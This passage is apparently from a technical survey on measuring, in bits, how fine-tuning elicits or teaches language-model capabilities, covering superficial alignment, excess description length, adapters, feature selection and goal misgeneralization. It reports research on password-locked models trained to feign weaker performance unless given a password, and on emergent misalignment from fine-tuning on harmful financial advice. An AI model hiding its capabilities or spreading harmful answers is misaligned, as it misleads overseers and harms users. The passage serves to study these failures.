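A prompt can also show that a fine-tuning codelength includes more bits than a behavior needs. Suppose it takes 2,000 surplus bits to fine-tune a model to reply in French, but the prompt "Answer in French" gives the same held-out loss. The prompt takes 128 bits even without compression, so at least 1,872 of the 2,000 bits come from how gradient training finds the behavior and aren't needed to specify it. The prompt's length is a better guide to what the model can already do, but the fine-tuning codelength is more relevant to how hard the behavior is to instill by fine-tuning.

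Shorter programs than those in the table may well exist. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to find some by storing a small amount of training data and a few learned numbers that adjusted the effect of each batch on each layer. This gave no clear improvement, and they don't know whether their programs were already close to the shortest possible or the method was poor. Requential coding might help, because the program only has to produce a model that does the task, not recover the exact training examples.

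### What post-training changes

Post-training, the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that developers do after pretraining, can greatly shorten the programs needed to reach a model's best performance. For the pretrained Olmo3-7B, Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed programs of about 5 million bits on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval. For the post-trained version, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought almost no further gain on either task. Post-training also raised the best scores. SmolLM3's went from 58.4 to 82.8 percent on GSM8K and from 49.6 to 70.5 percent on IFEval.

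Post-training may shorten the program by storing some of the information it would need in the model, whose contents conditional complexity doesn't count. Olmo3's developers used 45 billion tokens for post-training, after an intermediate stage with another 150 billion. The post-training data for both models also included the training data for GSM8K and IFEval, so the drop in program length on those tasks can't show how much post-training would shorten the program for a task it didn't cover. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap could partly explain the shorter programs, so they also compared the models on translation and on e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

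### The dispute over superficiality

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, take the hypothesis to mean that a small number of examples is enough to bring a model close to its best performance. They tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models on increasing amounts of data for math, coding, instruction following and questions that require several steps of reasoning. Performance kept rising, roughly as a power law

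$$P \propto D^{1/b},$$

where $P$ is performance, $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ is a constant fitted to the results. If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. Accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, so the law must eventually fail, but it fitted the results up to the dataset sizes they tried.

They also tested whether the models were learning more than style. They had GPT-4o classify the errors in wrong answers from Llama-3 models trained on 0, 100, 1,000 or all of the examples. Formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall. They also report that total errors on math problems correlated more closely with reasoning errors ($r^2 = 0.98$) than with formatting errors (0.93). This is little extra evidence, because with only four amounts of training, any two kinds of error that both decline will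 correlate strongly.

They also fine-tuned a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters on either LIMA's 1,000 general examples or 1,000 math examples. It solved 14.7 percent of GSM8K problems after the general examples and 46.5 percent after the math examples. On the math problems, GPT-4o still preferred the LIMA model's answers 84.4 percent of the time. Early evidence for the hypothesis relied heavily on such preference judgments, which can favor fluent answers even when they are wrong.

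Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a model can need little information to perform a task well and much more to perform it as well as possible. Their GSM8K results are consistent with this, since a program of 4,358 bits took Olmo3-32B to 72.2 percent and one about 275 times longer added only 6.2 points. Even their largest programs did not improve substantially on that score, and they accept that reaching the model's limit may take considerably more information. The two sides therefore disagree less about how performance improves than about whether "superficial" should describe the large early gain or the whole process.

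Vergara-Browne and colleagues also answer a critique by Chen and colleagues (2025), who count knowledge as superficial only if training the model's output layer alone can bring it out. By that standard, math reasoning is not superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that training only the output layer of Olmo3-7B gave neither high accuracy nor a short program. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 4,096 numbers per token, an output layer takes about 3.3 billion bits to store, far more than a prompt, which can change the model's answers without changing its parameters.

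The restated hypothesis is hard to refute because Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't specify how short the program or how high the score must be. Even the full GSM8K training set, at 30 million bits, is tiny compared with the terabytes of text used in pretraining. The hypothesis also assumes that the tasks are complex without a pretrained model, which the researchers couldn't measure directly. Their closest evidence is that a randomly initialized Olmo3-7B never scored above 1.1 percent on GSM8K with any of their methods, while the pretrained version reached 67.6 percent. This makes high complexity plausible, but a different kind of short program could still exist.

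The same gap limits a proposed use in AI safety, which is to measure how much releasing a model's parameters would help someone perform a dangerous task. The measure is the task's complexity without the model minus its complexity with the model. So far, only the complexity with the model has a useful upper bound, and subtracting an upper bound from an unknown quantity gives no reliable estimate.

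A short program also doesn't show whether the model had a capability before adaptation or acquired it from the examples, though excess description length (EDL) may help distinguish the two. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama-3's pretraining data ended, such as which artist had Spotify's most-streamed song of 2023. Models could only get these facts from later training or the prompt. Raghavendra and colleagues report that models already fine-tuned for multistep reasoning were better than the base model at learning such facts and using them to answer further questions. Each fact may still take very few bits to learn. If a model already assigns equal probability to 64 artists, identifying the right one takes 6 bits.

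## Distinguishing an existing capability from a newly taught one

Two models can do equally badly on a task for different reasons. Suppose both answer four-choice chemistry questions at random, so each is right 25 percent of the time and has a loss of 2 bits per question. One never learned any chemistry. The other did, but later training taught it to answer at random. After fine-tuning on 1,000 questions, both give the right answer with near certainty. If the loss stays at 2 bits for 500 questions in the first model and 5 in the second, then drops to zero, their codelengths are 1,000 and 10 bits, even though the two models have the same accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

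Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability. For translating single French words, a request to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that contains a French-English dictionary isn't. Prompting alone can't easily show that a model lacks a capability, because a better prompt may exist.

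Fine-tuning can either surface a capability the model already has, which is called elicitation, or teach it one it lacked. Donoway and colleagues consider the difference important for safety, because someone with little data and computing power may be able to elicit a dangerous capability that they couldn't have taught the model.

### The proposed signatures

The number of examples needed to reach the threshold would also separate the two chemistry models. Donoway and colleagues add a prediction about excess description length (EDL), which is the codelength minus the bits needed to encode the same number of labels at the final model's test loss. The researcher fine-tunes the same starting model on datasets of increasing size and divides each EDL by the number of examples. EDL per example should fall steadily as the dataset grows if training elicits an existing capability, but rise before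 falling if it teaches a new one. Donoway and colleagues also expect total EDL to be small relative to the improvement under elicitation, and large under teaching.

### Why EDL per example can rise

Donoway and colleagues explain the rise with the coupon-collector problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to collect every coupon in a set. In their model the coupons are concepts. Each example involves one of $K$ equally common concepts, and the learner masters a concept as soon as it trains on one example of it. Covering all the concepts takes on average

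$$K\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

examples. For 10 concepts this is about 29, because the later draws mostly repeat concepts that the learner has already met.

Suppose an example takes $\Delta$ bits if its concept is new and none if the concept is familiar. The probability that $n$ random examples all miss a given concept is $q^n$, where $q = 1 - 1/K$. The expected EDL is then

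$$\mathbb{E}[\text{EDL}] = \Delta\big[K(1 - q^n) - n\,q^n\big].$$

The first term is the codelength and the second is $n$ times the final test loss. The table uses 10 concepts and $\Delta = 10$ bits. Its last column is for a learner that has already learned all ten concepts and needs only one example, which takes 10 bits to encode, to identify that the task requires them.

| Examples | Concepts met | Codelength | Test loss | EDL | EDL per example, teaching | EDL per example, elicitation |
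|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 9.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 41.0 | 5.90 | 11.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 8.1 | 81.5 | 1.85 | 51.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| 29 | 9.5 | 95.3 | 0.47 | 81.6 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 100.0 | 0.00 | 100.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

With a single example, the label takes 10 bits to encode, but the final model lacks nine of the ten concepts. Its test loss is 9 bits, so EDL is 1 bit. With more examples, the final model becomes much better than the models that encoded the early labels, and EDL per example rises. Once training has covered nearly every concept, further examples add little to total EDL, so EDL per example falls.

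A peak in average EDL per example doesn't show that the learner has covered the whole task. Here the peak comes at 16 examples, while full coverage takes 29. Donoway and colleagues' approximation for large $K$ puts the peak at about $1.79K$ examples, so with 1,000 concepts it would come near 1,790 examples, while full coverage would take about 7,485. Their Proposition 5.4 describes EDL as accelerating when the number of examples approaches $K \ln K$, but according to their own formula, total EDL accelerates only up to about $K$ examples.

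### Experiments on language models

*Bits That Count* (2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, applies EDL to language models learning arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multistep reasoning. It reports that eliciting an existing capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large fraction of its maximum performance.

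Donoway and colleagues preview what appear to be the same experiments in their theory paper. The two signatures held on arithmetic and reasoning tasks across models including Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (1.5 to 14 billion) and TinyStories-1B. The preview doesn't give dataset sizes, which matter because an experiment that starts with too many examples can miss the rise. In the coupon-collector example, a researcher whose smallest dataset had 20 examples would see only a decline and might conclude that the model already had the capability.

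As a control, the researchers randomly permuted the labels, and EDL fell to nearly zero. Permuting the labels preserves the answers' format and overall frequencies, so the model can still learn both. This suggests that neither contributed much to the EDL with correct labels, unless the model's growing overconfidence canceled their effect in the control. The control can't distinguish elicitation from teaching, because both depend on a real relationship between inputs and labels.

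The most informative experiment changed what the model knew before the measurement. Donoway and colleagues first taught it a skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, and then fine-tuned it on a task that had previously shown the teaching signature. The task now showed the elicitation signature, and what they call its information thresholds fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This figure comes from the preview, which doesn't define the term or give the individual measurements or their spread. Elsewhere, the researchers describe such interventions as shifting the capacity of adapters by more than an order of magnitude, and *Bits That Count* reports that controlled experiments link the patterns causally to the model's prior knowledge.

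Teaching a model the skill first gives better evidence than comparing tasks, where researchers have to guess what pretraining taught the model. But the early training also takes information. If it uses 9,000 bits and the later task then takes 100 bits instead of 9,000, the model has learned most of the information earlier, and the total is no smaller. It would also help to compare the result with a model that received the same amount of early training on something unrelated, because extra training might make a model quicker to learn any new task. The preview doesn't mention such a comparison.

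### How much an adapter can absorb

The preview also gives thresholds for low-rank adapters. Donoway and colleagues divide EDL by the number of trainable parameters and look for the value above which an adapter does markedly worse than full fine-tuning. They put it at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and above 1 bit per parameter for teaching. For the earlier rank-8 adapter with 65,536 parameters, that would be about 655 to 6,554 bits for elicitation and more than 65,536 bits for teaching. *Bits That Count* reports that such limits predict when adapters will underperform, but these numbers come from the preview.

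Storage capacity alone can't explain the elicitation threshold, because an adapter that can hold more than 65,536 bits of a new skill has room for 6,554 bits about an existing one. Donoway and colleagues suggest that there is little new structure to encode during elicitation, so performance levels off while EDL per parameter is still low. They leave the theoretical basis for both thresholds open.

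The teaching threshold is at least plausible when compared with an estimate of how much whole models can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on controlled sets of facts and estimated that the models could store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even with each parameter reduced to 8 bits. An adapter may have a different capacity because it can change the model only in limited ways.

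*LoRA Without Regret*, a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 models. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each condition so that a badly chosen rate wouldn't look like a lack of capacity. Adapters performed about as well as full fine-tuning within a range that depended on dataset size and the number of adapter parameters, and that range covered most post-training uses. This supports the idea of a capacity limit, but not the claim that the limit differs between eliciting a capability and teaching one.

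### Training a few random parameters

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS, 2025) measures elicitation by the number of parameters that training needs to change. For each number of parameters, it reports how much of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one is recovered. If the pretrained model solves 20 percent of problems and full fine-tuning raises this to 60 percent, a model that solves 40 percent has recovered half the gap.

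Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50 percent of the gap. Recovering 95 percent required training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny fraction of a model with billions. The recovered share followed an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of trained parameters increased. The pattern held across task formats, subject areas, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

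These counts give an upper bound on the bits needed to describe the change in the model. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters take 1,600 bits. Bob can work out which parameters they are from a shared random seed, so their positions add almost no bits. If researchers had instead picked the most useful parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model, identifying each one could have taken about 33 bits, roughly twice the 16 bits needed for its value.

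Like the short prompt in the previous section, a small set of trained parameters can show that a fine-tuning codelength includes more bits than the improvement needs. But the parameter count doesn't indicate how many examples training needs to find the right values, and setting even ten parameters well might take the entire dataset.

The study offers parameter counts only as a potential way to distinguish elicitation from teaching. A stronger test would be to count the parameters needed for a skill the model is known to lack, then teach the model that skill and count again.

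### Password-locked models

Before researchers proposed EDL, Greenblatt and colleagues studied elicitation by counting examples. To test whether fine-tuning could reveal hidden capabilities, they trained language models, mostly with about 7 billion parameters, to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then fine-tuned these password-locked models on good answers to prompts without the password.

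For writing code, solving math problems and explaining errors in code, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and training on 512 demonstrations wasn't much better than training on 4. For MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, recovery took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a long answer contains more information than a choice among four options and is harder to memorize.

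Two tasks that need very different numbers of examples may differ much less in bits. If one task needs 300 multiple-choice answers at 2 bits each, they take about 600 bits. If another needs a single 400-token solution at a hypothetical 0.5 bits per token, it takes 200 bits. The multiple-choice task would then need 300 times as many examples but only three times as many bits.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also restored performance on the others. Training on one MMLU subject often restored performance on other subjects too, even when each had its own password, though results varied by subject and separate passwords hid the capabilities less well. A few hundred biology answers can't have taught a model physics, so this transfer is good evidence of elicitation, and it doesn't depend on measuring EDL.

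The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. When the answers came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their performance with the password, however many examples they trained on. Failure to recover a capability after training on many examples therefore doesn't show that it is absent. Without good demonstrations, reinforcement learning that rewarded the models' own correct answers could often recover the capability. It worked poorly when a locked model almost never produced a correct answer to reward.

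One experiment tested whether the models were easy to unlock because fine-tuning had hidden the capability only superficially. Small networks learned to apply a sequence of simple functions to four digits, and without the password they skipped half of the 32 functions. Networks locked from the start of training needed 2 to 4 times as much data to unlock as those locked by later fine-tuning, but they still needed few demonstrations overall.

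Greenblatt and colleagues caution that naturally hidden capabilities may be harder to elicit, because they had explicitly trained their password-locked models to perform the tasks well when given the password. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) extended this work to another way of hiding capabilities, and found that successful elicitation depends on both the technique and how the capability was hidden. The figure of one demonstration therefore applies to password-locked models, which are probably a favorable case for elicitation.

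### Partial knowledge and simple new skills

Most tasks probably involve some knowledge the model has and some it lacks, so *Bits That Count* describes the signatures as evidence of the predominant learning mechanism. In the coupon-collector model, for example, if the learner already knows seven of the ten concepts, every EDL figure in the teaching columns falls to 30 percent of its original value. The total approaches 30 bits instead of 100, but EDL per example still peaks at 16 examples.

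If the learner lacks only one concept, the total approaches 10 bits, as in the elicitation column. Yet EDL per example still rises until the 16th example, because an example of the missing concept comes up only once in ten draws on average. The total depends on how many concepts are missing, but the shape of the curve depends on how rare they are, so a rising curve can't show whether the model lacked most of the capability or a small part of it.

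A simple new skill can also look elicited. Suppose researchers invent a word for one of 64 familiar objects. As with the 64 artists in the previous section, identifying the right one takes 6 bits, and a single example supplies them. With more examples, EDL per example falls from 6 bits to 3, then 2, and so on. The model can't have learned the word's meaning before training, because the researchers had only just chosen it. EDL is low because the new fact is easy to specify using concepts the model already has.

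For harder skills, the result depends on the shape of the loss-data curve. If a learner's loss after $n$ examples is $1/\sqrt{n}$ nats above its lowest possible value, its EDL per example is also about $1/\sqrt{n}$ nats, which falls from about 0.1 at 100 examples to 0.01 at 10,000. EDL per example never shows the initial rise, even if the model started with no relevant knowledge. The proposed signature of teaching therefore depends on the loss staying high for a while before it falls.

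The definition of possessing a capability has a gray area. A full French-English dictionary in the prompt clearly supplies the ability to translate single words, while three example translations probably don't. At some length between the two, a prompt starts to supply part of the capability. Codelength places these cases on a scale in bits, but it doesn't determine where elicitation ends and teaching begins.

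For estimating risk, whether a capability already existed or was newly taught may matter less than how much information it takes to produce the behavior. Someone who can instill a dangerous behavior with 6 bits doesn't need to know whether the model already had it. The distinction matters more for predicting what else the model can do, because unlocking one hidden capability may restore many others, while teaching the model the meaning of an invented word probably won't.

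### Whether the signatures survive a change of learner

The preview reports that the signatures were robust across model families and sizes. It also compares adapters with full fine-tuning. Learning rate and batch size could change the shape of the curve, but the preview doesn't mention tests that vary them.

Suppose an elicited behavior needs only one large update. At a high learning rate, the excess loss disappears after the first example, and EDL per example falls from then on. At a much lower rate, each example might remove only 2 percent of the remaining excess loss, and EDL per example would rise for nearly 90 examples before falling. The second run would look like teaching a new capability, even though the starting model and the behavior are the same in both runs.

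Large batches can also make EDL per example rise as the dataset grows. If the whole dataset fits into one batch, the starting model encodes every label, so EDL per example is the starting model's average loss minus the final test loss. Suppose the starting loss is 2 bits and the batch size is 32. After several epochs of training, the test loss is 0.5 bits with 8 examples and 0.2 bits with 32. EDL per example rises from 1.5 to 1.8 bits, even though the model learned most of the behavior from the first 8 examples.

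To check for these effects, a researcher can change the learning rate, as in the earlier protocol, use a batch size of one, and start with datasets of only a few examples. Small datasets give noisy results, though. Donoway and colleagues show that the uncertainty in EDL per example shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples. If the loss on a single example has a standard deviation of 1 bit, a run with 4 examples has a standard error of at least about 0.5 bits per example. Reducing that to 0.05 bits would require averaging about 100 independent runs, each with newly drawn examples.

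## Predicting which of two behaviors training selects

Several behaviors can fit the same training examples, and some developers hope that training will select the intended one because it is the simplest. Codelength could help them predict whether it will, but only if models tend to learn the behavior that takes the fewest bits.

### When an exact rule pays for itself

Suppose a simple rule takes 30 bits to describe but gives the wrong label on 5 percent of examples, while an exact rule takes 300 bits and is always right. A predictor that follows the simple rule does best if it gives its answer a probability of 0.95. On average, it then uses

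$$0.05 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.05} + 0.95 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.95} \approx 0.2864$$

bits per example, while the exact rule uses none. For $n$ examples, the totals are $30 + 0.2864n$ bits and 300 bits, so the exact rule gives the shorter total only if

$$n > \frac{300 - 30}{0.2864} \approx 943.$$

With 500 examples, the simple rule's total is 173 bits. With 2,000, it is 603 bits, about twice the exact rule's total. If the simple rule were wrong on only 1 percent of examples, it would use 0.081 extra bits per example, and the exact rule's total would become smaller after about 3,340 examples. If the simple rule were never wrong on the training examples, the exact rule's total would never be smaller.

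The rule that fits the labels exactly isn't always the one developers want. Suppose human judges mislabel 5 percent of answers. The intended rule, "approve correct answers", then disagrees with 5 percent of the labels, while "approve whatever the judges approve" fits them all. If the intended rule takes 30 bits and the judges' rule takes 300, a learner that minimizes total codelength would start with the intended rule and switch to the judges' rule after 943 examples.

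### Predicting the switch in small networks

Marty and colleagues tested whether neural networks switch rules at the point this kind of calculation predicts. The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. Each image also had a color, and some had a "watermark", a pattern of black and white pixels along the right edge.

In the first experiment, the digit's shape always determined the label, and its color matched the label in 75 percent of images. A network that used only color would need about 0.81 bits per label. If, for illustration, shape took 1,000 more bits to learn than color, the network would switch to shape at about 1,230 examples.

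In the second experiment, the researchers flipped 15 percent of the labels, so a network that used the shape could be at most 85 percent accurate. Half of the images used one color scheme and half used the reverse, which made color useless by itself. Each scheme had its own set of 50 watermarks, so a network that memorized all 100 could identify the scheme and then read the label from the color without error.

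To estimate how many bits each rule takes, Marty and colleagues shuffled every feature except the one the rule uses, so that only that feature predicted the label. They trained networks on this data and subtracted the final model's loss from the prequential codelength. To get a total for each rule, they added its loss on the original data, multiplied by the number of examples. They did the same for partly trained networks, because a crude version of a rule can become worth using at a smaller dataset size than the full version. They predicted that networks would switch from one feature to the other at the dataset size where the best total for the second falls below the best total for the first.

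The comparison used new networks trained on the original data at many dataset sizes. A network's reliance on each feature was measured by how much its accuracy dropped when that feature was shuffled across the test images.

The networks switched from color to shape in the first experiment and from shape to watermarks in the second. When the researchers varied the noise and the number of watermarks, the predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976. The predictions were also close to the observed values, which a high correlation alone doesn't guarantee. Networks switched away from color sooner when it was noisier, and a larger set of watermarks delayed the switch to using them.

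The second experiment resembles the example with the judges. With more data, the networks relied less on the digit's shape, the only feature that would still work with new color schemes and watermarks. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the training data can sometimes keep a network using the intended rule.

The theory predicts that a learner switches from one feature to the other at a single dataset size, but the networks shifted gradually and used both features near the crossover. The candidates in the calculation used separate features, so none of them could represent this mixture.

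The networks were also small and started from random parameters, so the experiments didn't test whether pretraining makes the switch happen earlier, as in the bird example from the first section. The method requires the researcher to know the candidate rules in advance and to build data that isolates each one. This is easy with colored digits but much harder with a behavior such as seeking a judge's approval.

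### Which feature a fine-tuned language model uses

An earlier study of pretrained models, *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021), started from a puzzle about BERT. After fine-tuning on pairs of sentences, BERT judged that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences contain the same words. Yet probes could tell from BERT's representations who did what to whom with over 90 percent accuracy. In the training data, word overlap gave the right answer in 90 percent of the examples that had it, so a rule based on who did what to whom was both available and more accurate.

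Lovering and colleagues proposed that which feature a model uses depends on how easily it can extract each one and on how much evidence the training data provides against the shortcut. They measured ease of extraction by the prequential codelength of a classifier trained to detect the feature. They call this probing, but they trained all the model's parameters, so their figures are fine-tuning codelengths.

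They created 20 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In one, a sentence is grammatical if its verb agrees with its subject, while the shortcut accepts a sentence if the noun just before the verb is singular. Both rules accept "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman". Both rules fitted all 2,000 sentences in the initial training set. They then added ungrammatical sentences that the shortcut would accept, at rates from 0.1 to 50 percent. For each model, they recorded the lowest rate that gave nearly perfect performance.

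Models needed fewer of these counterexamples when the intended feature had a short codelength relative to the shortcut. The correlation between the required rate of counterexamples and the ratio of the two codelengths (shortcut divided by intended feature) was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. For RoBERTa, the rate correlated about as strongly with the shortcut's codelength alone (−0.73).

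The two-rule calculation suggests using the difference between the codelengths instead of their ratio. In a set of 2,000 sentences, a counterexample rate of 0.1 percent adds about 21 bits to the shortcut's total, and a rate of 1 percent adds about 142 bits. At the 1 percent rate, a learner that minimizes the total should adopt the intended rule if that rule takes up to about 142 bits more than the shortcut. The difference predicted slightly better than the ratio for BERT (−0.84) and T5 (−0.74), but 20 datasets are too few to tell which predicts better.

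Some training sets contained no counterexamples, so both rules fitted every sentence. Models trained on them still used the intended feature when it was easier to extract than the shortcut. This is the closest evidence for the developers' hope, and it shows that the hope depends on the intended feature being easier to extract.

In a separate experiment, a small network without pretraining classified sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was to check for the number 2, which had a codelength of about 0.4 kbits. When the intended rule was to check for the number 1, counterexamples to the shortcut in 0.1 percent of the data were enough for the network to learn that rule instead. When the intended rule was that the first and last numbers match, which had a codelength of about 398 kbits, the network kept using the shortcut even when counterexamples made up a large share of the data.

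The network overfitted the early blocks, so the codelength exceeded the 200 kbits that a uniform code would need for the 200,000 labels. The codelength still correctly predicted that the network would avoid the rule.

Lovering and colleagues note that they didn't establish that a model uses a feature because it is easy to extract. Features that are easy to extract might differ from the others in some further way that determines which one a model uses.

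*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) distinguishes a model's ability to extract a feature from its preference for using it. The researchers fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa on sentences that fitted a grammatical rule and a surface rule equally well. Models learned to represent grammatical features early in pretraining but needed far more data before they preferred them. This is compatible with Lovering and colleagues' results if the surface features stayed easier to extract even after the models had learned to represent the grammatical ones. A short codelength for one feature therefore predicts little unless we also know the codelength of the competing feature.

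*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) tested the same idea with reinforcement learning and found a bias towards features that are easier to extract. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) used codelength to measure how easily probes could extract shortcuts such as word overlap. Debiasing made these shortcuts easier to extract, as some methods did with gender in the earlier probing study. Codelength is therefore more useful for predicting which behavior training will select than for identifying which one it selected.

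### Narrow and general misalignment

Recent work on language models raises a similar question. A model fine-tuned on harmful answers in one area, such as risky financial advice, often starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions too, which is called emergent misalignment. A narrow behavior, giving harmful answers only about finance, would fit the training data just as well as the general one.

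*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work by Soligo and colleagues found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one. That work measured efficiency and stability, not codelength, so the result is consistent with the general behavior taking fewer bits but doesn't establish it.

Zhang and colleagues looked for alternatives to the general solution by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They searched for pairs of runs in which the run with the lower training loss also gave better answers to unrelated questions. The largest such advantage was small and shrank as they evaluated more answers. This could mean that the narrow solution is hard to reach, or only that changing the schedule is a poor way to look for it. The experiment compared training loss with harmfulness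 scores, so it didn't measure how many bits either behavior takes.

To measure that, researchers could build two datasets from the same mixture of financial and other questions. Only the financial answers would be harmful in the narrow dataset, while all answers would be harmful in the general one. Comparing the surplus description length (SDL) of the two datasets, measured from the same starting model, would show which behavior takes fewer bits to specify. It isn't obvious which would take fewer, because the narrow behavior leaves most answers unchanged but requires the model to learn which questions the exception covers.

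Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, predict the spread of harmful behavior without using codelength. They measured the distance between the original model's internal representation of each test prompt and its average representation of the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73. This figure somewhat overstates the relationship because they chose the layer with the best correlation for each model, but the pattern held across many layers. Open-ended prompts, which leave more room for a harmful answer, also tended to be closer to the training data in three of the four datasets.

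These results suggest that the choice between "narrow" and "general" may be too coarse, because the harmful behavior faded with distance instead of stopping at the edge of a subject. The rate of misaligned answers also fell by about half on average when Li and colleagues presented the same training content as code instead of advice. Distance gives a separate prediction for each new prompt, whereas a codelength gives one number for a whole behavior.

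### When two behaviors have the same codelength

The experiments with digits and sentences compared codelengths on data where the two rules give different labels. When the rules give the same labels, as with the judge's approval in the first section, Alice sends the same message for both rules. The codelengths are then equal for every learner, so comparing them can't distinguish the rules.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewards reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right. When they placed coins elsewhere, the agent usually ignored them and continued competently to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on correcting this failure, points out that "get the coin" and "go to the right" give identical rewards on the training levels, so the best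 policy there is the same for both. Recorded actions from those levels would have the same codelength whether we described them as getting the coin or going to the right.

A researcher could create levels with the coin in other places and record the actions of one player who always collects it and another who always runs right. Suppose the SDL is 60 bits for running right and 400 bits for collecting the coin. These figures measure how many bits are needed to specify each behavior when the examples distinguish the two. The original agent never had such examples, so using the figures to predict which behavior it learned requires the further assumption that training tends to select the behavior that needs fewer bits.

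Training the agent on the new levels wouldn't show which behavior it originally learned either, because the new levels can change what it learns. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels, the agent became much more likely to collect it in new positions. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level could find them anywhere.

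### Why simplicity doesn't identify an objective

Even an agent's behavior on new levels can fit more than one objective. An agent that runs to the end of every level might be heading for the wall there or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, it kept going. However, the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates when the agent was just in front of the wall. The critic and the policy, which chooses the agent's actions, had learned different substitutes for the coin, and a codelength for those actions covers only the policy's.

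*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a more general limit. It describes an agent by a reward function, which defines what the agent aims for, and a planner, which turns that aim into actions. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward. So even observing the agent in every possible situation doesn't identify its reward unless we also know something about its planner.

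Preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior isn't enough to identify its goal. An agent that collects coins might aim for coins and plan well, or it might aim to avoid coins and always choose the worst action for doing so. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner turns the first explanation into the second, so the shortest programs for the two differ only slightly in length. Armstrong and Mindermann also construct useless explanations that are among the simplest possible, such as one in which the reward is 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else.

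Their paper is about inferring human preferences, but the argument applies to any agent observed only through its behavior. They conclude that the observer needs further assumptions about the reward or the planner. Examining a network's internals might support some of these assumptions, but measuring codelengths can't.

### The case for codelength as a proxy

The assumption that training prefers shorter codelengths is exactly right for one kind of learner. Suppose a Bayesian learner averages the predictions of many noise-free rules and gives each rule $f$ a starting weight $w(f)$. The probability it gives to a sequence of labels is the total weight of the rules that fit them. If examples of $f$ eventually rule out every other rule, the codelength approaches

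$$L(f) = -\log_2 w(f).$$

For two rules $f$ and $g$, a researcher can measure $L(f)$ and $L(g)$ separately, with examples that distinguish them. Now suppose the same learner starts again and receives only examples that fit both. The examples leave the ratio of the weights unchanged, so the odds in favor of $f$ are

$$\frac{w(f)}{w(g)} = 2^{L(g) - L(f)}.$$

If $f$ takes 30 bits and $g$ takes 33, the odds are 8 to 1 in favor of $f$. For this learner, codelengths measured on unambiguous examples fully predict its preference on ambiguous ones.

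Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020) found in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* that ordinary training closely resembles this learner in simple cases. For a Bayesian model, the prequential codelength equals the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood, which statisticians use to choose between models. Gradient descent from random starting points can produce samples from the Bayesian posterior for linear models and idealized, infinitely wide networks. The losses during training then give an upper bound on the codelength.

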